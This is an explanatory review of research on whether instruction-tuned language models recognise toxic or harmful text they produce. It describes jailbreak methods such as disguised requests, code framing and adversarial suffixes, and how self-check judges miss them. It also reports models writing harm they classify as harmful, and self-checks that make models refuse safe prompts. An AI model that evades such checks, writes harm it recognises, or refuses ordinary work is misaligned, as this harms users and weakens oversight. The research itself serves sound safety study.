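# Whether instruction-tuned language models can reliably recognise toxicity they themselves generate

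## What toxicity and self-judgement mean, and how recognition is scored

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models learn from web pages, which contain plenty of abuse, so they can produce abuse themselves. They can also judge whether a text is toxic, and their judgements are often sensible.

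A language model can be used to check its own writing. The same model then acts as a writer, which produces the text, and as a judge, which classifies it. The judge's classification of the writer's text is a self-judgement. Researchers disagree about how useful self-judgements are. A separate check might catch most of the toxicity that the writer lets through. The model might also have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it while writing, or the judge might miss exactly what the writer missed.

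### Toxic and harmful

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to score online comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) quotes the definition: "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment; likely to make people leave a discussion". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, cites an experiment that contradicts the part about leaving, in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media. The review also notes that the public definition requires both rudeness and an effect on readers, while the instructions to Perspective's annotators require only one of the two. In practice, then, toxicity means roughly rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language.

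Harmful content is a wider category than toxicity. Polite instructions for building a bomb, for example, are harmful but not toxic. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. Implicit toxicity demeans people without slurs, threats or insults, and is harder to detect automatically. These distinctions matter because much of the research on self-judgement measured harm in general, and a model that reliably recognises bomb-making instructions will not necessarily recognise a subtly demeaning remark.

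People disagree about what is toxic even within the narrower category. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that ambiguity often arose from sarcasm, news-style accounts of violence, and text that quotes an insult to reject it. Ratings also vary with the rater's identity. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times higher for LGBTQ+ participants, other factors held constant.

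### What instruction tuning changes

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers. Developers usually add preference tuning, which rewards answers that people or another model rate higher, and at some stage they train the model to refuse harmful requests.

This reduces toxic output, though by how much depends on the prompt. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave base and tuned versions of two small open models the same toxic and non-toxic prompts, and scored the results with Perspective:

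| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe "toxicity probability" as an average score. That cannot be right, because they report a toxicity probability of 0.99 and an expected maximum score of 0.84 for the same Llama base model, and an average cannot exceed the expected maximum. The figures better fit the older definition, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of several continuations scores above 0.5. Under that definition, 62.8% would not mean that most individual replies were toxic. Under either definition, tuning removes most of the toxicity on ordinary prompts but leaves a great deal on toxic ones.

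*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found an effect in the same direction across 62 models, and a far larger one for Llama 2 13B. The base version of that model produced at least one toxic continuation in ten tries for 51% of prompts in English, German, French and Spanish, compared with 0.5% for the chat version.

That last number is hard to reconcile with *Decoding Hate* (2025), in which Piot and Parapar sent hateful messages to several chat models and counted how often the reply was also hate speech. On one of their two collections of messages, the chat version of Llama 2 13B had the highest rate, 68%, against 4.9% for GPT-4. An automatic classifier produced these counts, but human annotators who did not see its labels also ranked Llama 2 among the worst models in a sample. The two studies used different prompts and detectors, and perhaps different formatting. Jain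 and colleagues used the chat template that each model requires, whereas Piot and Parapar presented the hateful text "without any guiding context". If they left out the template, the model may have been continuing a hateful passage rather than answering it. Neither paper tests this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a model as having a single toxicity rate.

More recent instruction-tuned models still produce toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic ratios between 34% and 40% for four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, on prompts chosen as a stress test from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. Further training can also make tuned models more toxic. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further to reason step by step.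 On toxic prompts, the expected toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9% after training on worked examples of reasoning, and to 31.4% after reinforcement learning. An instruction forbidding toxic content lowered the score to 13.5% for the original models, but only to 40.9% for those trained on worked examples.

Everyday use looks much milder. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. One detector flagged 1.6% of the chatbots' turns and another 3.2%. People choose what to share, so these are not rates for all conversations, but they suggest that toxic replies are rare in normal use, which makes filtering them difficult. On every platform, users who wrote more toxic messages got more toxic replies. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of the chatbot Grok's public replies on X, found that the failures were mostly obscenity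 and casual rudeness. Some arose when the model picked up the user's hostile tone, which the study calls mirroring. A model judging its own output therefore often has to recognise toxicity in a reply that matches the tone of the conversation around it.

### Four abilities that go by one name

The claim that a model "knows" what is toxic can rest on quite different tests. A researcher may ask the model to classify a request before any response is written, or to classify a finished text by someone else, such as a forum comment or another model's output. The researcher may also ask the model to classify its own text. This can happen in a fresh context, meaning a new call that includes the text but not the conversation that produced it, or inside that conversation, with the user's messages and the model's earlier turns in view.

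A model that judges requests well may not judge texts well, because a non-toxic request can get a toxic reply. Gehman and colleagues gave five base models prompts that Perspective scored as non-toxic, and sampled 25 continuations for each. At least one continuation was toxic for 44% to 60% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even a perfect judge of prompts would have let all of these through. Hateful requests can also get non-toxic replies. In the human-annotated part of Piot and Parapar's study, more than 70% of the GPT models' answers to hateful messages argued against the hate.

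A model that can recognise toxicity in other people's text will not necessarily recognise it in its own. Standard test sets consist largely of human comments, with human slang and slurs. An instruction-tuned model's toxic output is likely to look different, because training has already removed much of the crude material. What remains may be exactly what the model doesn't recognise as demeaning. Only an own-output test, in which the judge rates text it produced itself, can show whether it recognises its own toxicity.

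A model may judge its own reply differently in the original conversation than in a fresh context. The conversation holds information that the model may need, such as that an insult is a quotation, and this could improve its verdict. But the conversation also shows that the model wrote the reply, and that the user's tone made the reply seem natural. Both could make the verdict more lenient. The tendency to rate text as safer because the conversation implies that one wrote it is called self-attribution bias. A good result in a fresh context doesn't show which of these effects is stronger.

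The literature has blurred these lines from early on. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, coined "self-diagnosis" for a model's ability to detect undesirable attributes in its own output. Their method puts a text *x* in quotation marks, adds the question whether it contains an attribute *y* (a threat, say), and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the next word being "Yes" or "No":

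p(y | x) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The result is a score between 0 and 1 that needs no training examples. All the test sentences came from GPT-2, and a footnote extends the term to cover one model judging another's text. T5, the strongest judge in the study, wrote none of the sentences. Gehman and colleagues, who supplied them, worked mainly with the smallest GPT-2. If that version generated the test sentences, only the smallest judge was strictly judging its own output, and it did no better than chance.

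### Scoring a judge

To score a judge one needs a reference label for each text, a verdict from people or from another classifier that counts as correct. Take an invented example in which a model writes 1,000 replies and then judges them:

| Reference label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of toxic texts that the judge passes, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Papers often report accuracy instead, which is 93.5% here (935 correct verdicts out of 1,000). That is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a judge would get by passing every text.

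Many judges give a score rather than a yes or no, so the two rates depend on the threshold for calling a text toxic. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. Suppose two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The toxic text scores higher in five of the six toxic–acceptable pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

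AUROC does not measure whether the threshold in use is a good one. A judge could score every toxic text above every acceptable one, for an AUROC of 1, and still miss every toxic text because all the scores fall below the threshold. How well a filter works depends on its miss rate and false alarm rate at that threshold.

All of these measures also depend on which texts go into the test. For each attribute, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective rated most likely to show it and the 10,000 it rated least likely. Leaving out the sentences in between makes the task easier than judging whatever a model writes.

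### How far the reference labels can be trusted

Much of the field's labelling goes back to RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model is given the first half as a prompt, and Perspective scores its continuation. A score above 0.5 usually counts as toxic. The method needs no human raters, so it is cheap enough to run on dozens of models.

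Perspective does well on the kind of text it learned from, with an AUROC of 0.97 on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, but it agrees less with human raters on machine-written text. Three of the paper's authors rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.83 on the human-written documents and at 0.65 on GPT-2's. A sample of 100 is small (the usual 95% interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.52 to 0.75), but the drop is a concern because self-judgement involves machine-written text. It also limits what a comparison with Perspective can show. The toxicity judgements of the largest GPT-2 in Schick and colleagues' study correlated with Perspective's at 0.64, about as well as the human raters' had. We can't tell from that number alone whether the remaining disagreement was the model's mistake or Perspective's.

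The problem is worse for models that already produce little toxicity. Welbl and colleagues applied increasingly strong detoxification to a language model and had people rate the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75. Perspective's average score for these outputs stayed around 0.85, while the average human rating fell to nearly zero. In one detoxified model, 30.2% of the high-scoring texts contained the word "gay". A self-judge that reasonably labelled such a text non-toxic would be scored as having missed toxicity. Perspective also makes the opposite error. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it systematically misses implicit hate speech, so a self-judge that misses it too is scored as correct.

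The labels have also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023 reduced the number of toxic prompts from 21,744 to 11,676. The text was unchanged, but Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a widely used benchmark, moved one OpenAI model up from 35th place to 23rd.

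Different detectors can disagree even on the same day. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify safety risks. Their scores correlated at 0.78 overall, but were opposite on some texts. A furious, swearing diary entry about a bad day scored 0.93 for toxicity on Perspective and 0.01 for risk on Llama Guard. After a pornographic prompt, a continuation that only invited the reader to click a link scored 0.02 on Perspective and 0.97 on Llama Guard, presumably because Llama Guard took the prompt into account. Both detectors are working properly, but Perspective responds to rude language and Llama Guard to unsafe subject matter. A self-judge scored against the wrong one will therefore look worse than it is.

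As of early December 2026, Perspective still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that later work can compare against a fixed set of scores.

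No single successor has taken over. Some researchers use Detoxify, an open-source classifier, as *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) does for continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify learned from datasets that Jigsaw released, however, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent. OpenAI's moderation service uses thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing the name. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma work from a written policy, which makes them flexible but leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy. The choice can reverse a ranking. In Yan and colleagues' data, Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's turns and 3.7% of Grok's, while OpenAI's service flagged 3.1% and 6.3%. (The Claude sample was small, and the Detoxify threshold was a very low 0.1.)

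Others now ask a general-purpose language model for the label. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, did so because they wanted to measure how severe toxicity was, while Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. On English texts, GPT-4.1-nano's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and Gemma 3 4B's had a correlation of 0.72. They chose Gemma because it cost about a tenth as much, which seems reasonable for social media posts. Using a language model's labels to score self-judgement is riskier, because two models that learned from similar data may miss the same toxic remark, and their shared mistake will then count as a success. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and they seem necessary here for at least a sample of the texts.

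## The case that a model can recognise toxic text it has written

The optimistic view is that judging text is much easier than writing safely, so a model can fail at writing and still judge well. A chat model writes its reply one word at a time and cannot delete what it has written. It also writes in response to the user's prompt, which may be designed to draw out abuse. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) explains that models learn to continue text plausibly before they learn anything about safety. If a reply opens with "Absolutely!", further agreement is a more plausible continuation than a refusal.

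A model checking its own reply has the complete text, including an ending that did not exist when it began writing, and only has to answer yes or no. In a fresh context, it also doesn't see the user's prompt, so it is no longer keeping up a role-play or finishing something it promised to write. If this is right, whatever led the model to write something toxic should not affect its judgement, and a second call to the same model should catch most toxic replies.

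Some evidence from inside the models suggests that producing harm and recognising it are separable. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) jailbroke three instruction-tuned models (bypassed their safety training) and collected their harmful replies. They estimated how much each parameter, one of the billions of numbers that training adjusts, contributed to those replies. They then set the parameters that mattered for harmful replies but not for ordinary ones to zero. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with eight billion. Afterwards the models produced far less harmful content when jailbroken, including hate speech, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

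This experiment only partly supports the optimistic view. The models could still recognise harmful requests after the researchers damaged their ability to produce harm. A model that judges its own output must recognise harm in its own replies, and must do so when its safety training has failed. The separation between recognising and producing harm may also depend on safety training. Mistral 7B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without explicit safety training, showed no separation once the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse.

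### Self-diagnosis

The behavioural evidence starts with self-diagnosis, in which Schick and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and "No" as answers to a question about a text. For example, the model might be asked whether "I'm going to hunt you down!" contains a threat. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, the score is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. A text counts as a threat if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose using 2,000 separate examples.

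They repeated this for six attributes that Perspective also scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The largest GPT-2 classified 72.7% of sentences correctly and the largest T5 87.3%, averaged over six test sets of 20,000 sentences each, while the smallest GPT-2 performed at chance. The larger models could therefore detect toxicity to some extent, although nobody had trained them to do so.

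The models' verdicts depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" sharply reduced accuracy for almost every model, although the question stayed the same. When the prompt asked only about "toxic language" without defining it, the larger models still did reasonably well, but the smaller models' accuracy fell to chance.

These results are weak evidence about instruction-tuned models, because GPT-2 and T5 are base models. The test also left out borderline sentences. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, found that the ability nearly disappears on harder material. They asked GPT-2 the same kind of yes-or-no question about three collections of social media posts that people had written and labelled. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on toxic and non-toxic posts.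 Guessing scores about 0.5. With the best question they found for each collection, GPT-2 scored 0.55, 0.50 and 0.53. A question that listed several adjectives, such as "rude" and "hateful", scored 0.35 on one of the collections.

Wang and Chang did slightly better, with scores of 0.57 to 0.60, by using the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to posts instead of asking it for a verdict. They compared a post's probability after an instruction to write something offensive with its probability after an instruction to write something inoffensive, adding a few sample posts to show the style. If the first probability was higher, they classified the post as toxic. For this base model, then, the probabilities used to generate text were a better guide to toxicity than its verdicts. This is the opposite of what we would expect on the optimistic view, though the differences are small.

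### What instruction tuning adds

Newer instruction-tuned models are much better judges, at least of other models' text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* asked nine models to classify 10,000 texts from ToxiGen as toxic or not. Six of the results were:

| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.7% | 46.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini, instruction-tuned | 0% | 19.5% |
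| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 1.1% |

The base version of Llama 3.1 caught every toxic text but also flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. The tuned version made almost no mistakes. The study concludes that tuned models consistently outperform their base models, but it tested only this pair. Llama 2's chat version, which is also tuned, wrongly flagged nearly as many acceptable texts as the base Llama 3.1. The AUC reported for each model (0.995 for the tuned Llama 3.1 and 0.734 for its base) is just the average of the share of toxic texts caught and the share of acceptable texts passed, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranks texts by toxicity.

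A miss rate of zero is surprisingly good for mostly implicit toxicity, which people often disagree about. The test may have been easier than it sounds, since one of the study's examples strings several hostile statements together. Still, the newer models can clearly detect a lot of demeaning text that contains no slurs. If they miss toxicity in their own replies, a general inability to recognise it is probably not the only reason.

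Explicitly asking for a verdict also seems to help. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave models ordinary tasks that involved harmful text from the user. When the prompt told them to do a safety check first, the rate of harmful responses fell below 5% for several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. In more than 93.5% of cases, the models' verdicts matched what they did next. However, the models were still judging text supplied by users, not text they had generated.

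### Judging replies that a trick produced

Phute and colleagues ran an own-output test. They got GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to produce 50 harmful and 50 benign replies each, using requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied when the request came in a fictional or well-meaning frame, and Llama 2 when the prompt had already begun the answer for it. Each reply then went, without the conversation, to a new instance of the same model or of the other one, with the question whether it was harmful. The researchers placed the question either before the reply or after it:

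| Judge | Writer | Harmful replies caught (question first / last) | False alarms (question first / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

When the question came last, both models recognised 98% (49 out of 50) of their own harmful replies. The prompts that had led them to write those replies had almost no effect on their ability to recognise them as harmful.

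Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign replies, including an explanation of how to open a spreadsheet, when the question about harm came before the text, and 9% when it came after. Phute and colleagues suggest that putting the question first primes the model to be overcautious. This is consistent with how these models process text, from left to right, so that a question at the end cannot affect how they process the words before it. Schick and colleagues had also put their question last. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms in either order, so the problem may mainly affect less capable models.

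With only 50 harmful replies per model, the true rate behind the 98% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The researchers also hand-picked Llama 2's replies for being explicitly harmful, which removed the borderline cases where a judge would struggle most. AdvBench includes requests for racist material as well as for things like bomb-making instructions, and the study doesn't report results for toxic replies separately.

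*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger kind of attack, in which an algorithm searches for a string of apparent gibberish that makes the writer comply with a harmful request. It compared three settings, in which the judge was given only the request, only the reply, or both. Judging only the request takes the least compute, because a blocked request needs no reply. Judging only the reply keeps the user's words away from the judge. Judging both takes the most compute but gives the judge the context.

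The test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without a judge, the attack succeeded on 95% of them against Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, and on 45% against Llama 2. When Vicuna judged its own replies, the success rate fell to 0% if it was given only the reply and 3% if it was given both the request and the reply. For Llama 2 the rates were 1% and 2%. The judge's instructions described the text as "your previous output", so telling the model that the text was its own did not stop it from flagging it. Commercial moderation services did far worse on Vicuna's replies. OpenAI's left the success rate at 86% and Perspective at 60%, although Perspective is designed to detect rude language and most of these replies were polite instructions for doing harm.

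The reply-only results are better evidence that a model can recognise harm than the request-only results, because the replies normally contained no gibberish. The judge did even better when it saw only the requests, flagging every harmful one. But those requests included the same gibberish that had jailbroken the writer, and the judge may have been reacting to that. When Brown and colleagues attached such a string to 100 harmless requests, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and GPT-4 flagged 68. With a row of exclamation marks instead, Vicuna flagged 91.

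False alarms on ordinary requests were rare. Vicuna flagged two of the 100 harmless requests, and Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none. The study reports only F1 scores for replies, so the counts given here are calculated from those scores. Vicuna flagged three of its own 100 harmless replies when it saw only the reply, and eight when it also saw the request. Llama 2 flagged none of its own in either setting. However, the harmless requests were for things like brewing coffee or drawing a portrait, so they were all clearly harmless. The labelling of harmful replies was also crude, since any answer to a harmful request counted as harmful if it contained no refusal phrases.

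Attackers weaken the judge when they target it too, but in Brown and colleagues' tests the writer and judge together still let through less than the writer alone.

### Whether the early results hold up

Two later studies tried the self-check of Phute and colleagues on newer models. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, tested it against seven methods of disguising harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the final reply contained no refusal phrase:

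| Model | Success rate, average of seven disguises (no check / self-check) | Success rate, requests disguised as code (no check / self-check) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% / 25% | 96% / 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% / 29% | 100% / 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 7% | 100% / 26% |

On plain requests from AdvBench, the self-check brought the success rate to zero for all three models, though they had refused at least 92% of these requests without it. On disguised requests it still helped a lot, but it was far from catching 98%. Dividing the average success rate with the check by the rate without it gives a rough miss rate of 34% for Gemma, 43% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. The true miss rates are probably lower, because a reply without a refusal phrase can still be harmless. On a harm scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, GPT-4o gave the final replies with the self-check an average of 1.67 for Gemma, 2.10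 for Qwen and 1.18 for Llama.

The self-check failed mostly on requests disguised in particular ways. When the request looked like a programming task, the self-check stopped only a small share of Gemma's and Qwen's replies. GPT-4o rated Qwen's replies 4.10 on average, so many of them were harmful. These failures probably occurred because the disguise carries over into the reply. A fresh context removes the user's prompt, but that doesn't help if the harmful content is still embedded in code. The same could be true of toxic language, because a demeaning stereotype in a short story is still part of the story when the judge reads it. Ding and colleagues did not test this, since they did not report toxic replies separately.

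The self-check also did more harm than the earlier tests suggested. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, it lowered Gemma's score from 69% to 50% and Llama's from 75% to 59%. A filter that only blocks replies can lower a score only by blocking correct answers, so the judge seems to have flagged more than a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and about a fifth of Llama's.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, got a less favourable result on safety. They used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones containing alarming words, and ran six models with and without the self-check:

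| Model | Unsafe prompts answered (no check / self-check) | Safe prompts refused (no check / self-check) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% / 16.0% | 6.8% / 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% / 12.0% | 6.4% / 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% / 7.5% | 4.8% / 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% / 25.6% | 0.4% / 4.8% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% / 25.5% | 0.8% / 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% / 14.0% | 8.0% / 21.6% |

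The self-check barely changed how many unsafe prompts got an answer, and it made every model refuse more safe ones. Gemma's rise from 11.1% to 12.0% of unsafe prompts answered must be noise, because a check that only blocks replies cannot add any. Refusals of everyday questions rose less, by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Llama, Mistral and Qwen lost less than two points on health, law and mathematics questions from a harder version of MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses that Ding and colleagues found. Perhaps the two groups worded or placed the self-check question differently, which had already mattered a great deal for Llama 2.

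These figures do not show that the judges missed harmful text, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues recorded whether a prompt got an answer, not whether the answer was harmful. A model can answer an unsafe prompt with a warning or with harmless generalities, and a judge is right to let such a reply through. All the models in the last two tables are also small and date from 2024. A larger model might well judge better, as GPT-3.5 judged better than Llama 2, but it might also write harmful text that is harder to recognise.

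A difference in the prompts could plausibly explain why the self-check helped so much less on XSTest than in the earlier tests. Phute and colleagues and Brown and colleagues used tricks to make models write text they would normally refuse to write, and the same models usually recognised that text as harmful once the trick was removed. XSTest uses no tricks. If a model answers one of its unsafe prompts, its training did not lead it to treat the request as harmful, and the judge has had the same training, so it may miss the harm too.

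## The case that models know what is harmful but do not use the knowledge while writing

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, but it may also answer a request that it classifies as harmful when asked. The recognition-production gap consists of cases in which a model produces content that it classifies as harmful. Asking a model to check its own output will not help much with harm it doesn't recognise, so a self-check could achieve more if most toxic output falls into this gap.

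### Measuring the gap

*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the gap between what models recognise as harmful and what they write. The measurement was meant to show the need for the paper's training method, also called SDGO, which rewards a model for acting on its own verdicts. The researchers took harmful requests from AdvBench and produced 500 disguised versions with ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that rewords a request and embeds it in an innocent-looking task. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in two sizes each, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received every request in two separate calls, once to answer it and once to classify it as "Harmful" or "Harmless".

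Almost every model recognised far more of the requests as harmful than it resisted. Qwen2.5 72B classified all of them as harmful but still gave harmful answers to 79%.

Combining the verdict on a request with the answer to it gives four possible outcomes. Ding and colleagues report enough figures to work out all four for two smaller models, from a further test with 480 requests and four different jailbreaks. GPT-4o decided whether the answers were harmful:

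| Model's verdict on the request | Model's answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 51% | 13% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 21% | 62% |
| Harmless | Safe | 15% | 6% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 13% | 19% |

(The paper gives the two middle rows and the overall rate of harmful answers, which was 34% for Llama and 81% for Qwen. The other two rows follow by subtraction.)

The paper's "safety gap" is the share of requests for which verdict and behaviour disagree:

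safety gap = (judged harmful, answered harmfully + judged harmless, answered safely) / all requests

This comes to 36% for Llama and 68% for Qwen. It is an odd measure of safety because it adds a dangerous outcome to one that does no damage. A model that judged every request harmless and gave a harmful answer to all of them would have a safety gap of zero. Only the second row of the table measures the recognition-production gap itself, which is 21% for Llama and 62% for Qwen.

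The table also shows that 62% of Llama's harmful answers and 77% of Qwen's were to requests that the model itself classified as harmful. Refusing all such requests would have prevented these answers, but not the remaining 38% and 23%, where the model misjudged the request as well. So even in evidence gathered to demonstrate the gap, a sizeable minority of failures occurred because the model did not recognise the request as harmful.

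The two models also differ in how closely their behaviour follows their verdicts. Llama answered harmfully 29% of the time when it classified the request as harmful and 46% of the time when it didn't, so whatever led it to recognise harm also made it somewhat more careful. Qwen's rates were 83% and 76%, so its verdicts had essentially no bearing on what it wrote.

There are two problems with treating these results as evidence about self-judgement. The first is that the models judged requests, and a model that judges requests well may not judge its own replies well.

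The other problem is that every request in the test was harmful, so a judge that always answered "Harmful" would have scored 100%. The judging prompt made this more likely by asking about "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content", which covers a lot of ordinary text. Models can also react to the disguise itself, as they did to the jailbreak gibberish in Brown and colleagues' study. The smaller models in the table did not flag 25% to 28% of the requests, so they were not always answering "Harmful", but the largest Qwen2.5's perfect score is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate.

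### The gap on undisguised prompts

The gap is much smaller when nobody is trying to trick the model. In an appendix to *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a test on the harmful prompts in an OpenAI moderation dataset, which covers categories such as hate speech, violence and sexual content. They first asked a model whether each prompt was unsafe, then had the same model answer it with no added safety instructions. An automated safety assessment scored the answers. For about 5% of the harmful prompts, the model recognised the risk and still gave a harmful answer.

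One of the two models they show is Qwen2.5 72B, whose gap was 79% in Ding and colleagues' test. The two studies used different requests, judging prompts and scoring methods, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The disguise is a more likely explanation, because wrapping a request in an innocent-looking task makes an answer seem appropriate, while a model that only has to classify the request can still recognise what is being requested. A model's gap therefore grows with the pressure to answer.

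Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal judgement cannot guarantee safe output, and that systems need an explicit detection step. Their result supports this, but the detection step could be the model's own classification of the prompt. Blocking every prompt that the model classified as unsafe would have stopped every answer counted in the 5%. It would not have stopped harmful answers to prompts that the model classified as safe, which the 5% leaves out.

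### A verdict given before the answer

If a model knows what is harmful but doesn't use that knowledge while writing, asking it to judge whether the content is harmful just before it writes should help. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, by Chu, Qu and colleagues, provides the clearest test. Its main experiment measured how models behave when they aren't asked for that judgement. The researchers had an uncensored model answer harmful questions and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. They then gave each answer to nine instruction-tuned models with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating it, summarising it, or writing a story based on it.

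Averaged over all nine models, 51% of the passages led to a harmful reply when the task was translation, but only 7% did when the task was to write new posts on the passage's topic about an invented ethnic group. The models were evidently much more careful when composing text than when translating it.

They also produced harmful replies to hateful passages less often than to most other kinds of harmful passage. A hateful passage led to a harmful reply on 0.9 of the nine tasks on average, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence. Newer models were not consistently safer. Passages containing threatening harassment led GPT-5.2 to produce harmful replies on 4.6 of the nine tasks, and the older GPT-4 Turbo on 0.7.

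The check-first experiment was narrower, using only the 94 hateful passages, the translation task and six of the models. Two people labelled the replies. Because the passages were hateful, this is one of the few results about the gap that concern toxic language specifically. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation of every passage. When the prompt included an instruction to check the passage before starting, the rate fell to 28%. For the other five models, it was below 5%.

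Chu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models not to do a safety check. This made little difference for most of them, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations rose by 23 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have been doing some kind of check by default, which the instruction switched off.

The match rate of over 93.5% between verdict and action, mentioned earlier, allows at most six mismatches across 94 passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo still produced about 26 harmful translations when it had to give a verdict first, so it had wrongly judged at least 20 of those passages acceptable. The check almost closed the gap between recognition and production, but the model still failed to recognise at least 21% of the hateful passages.

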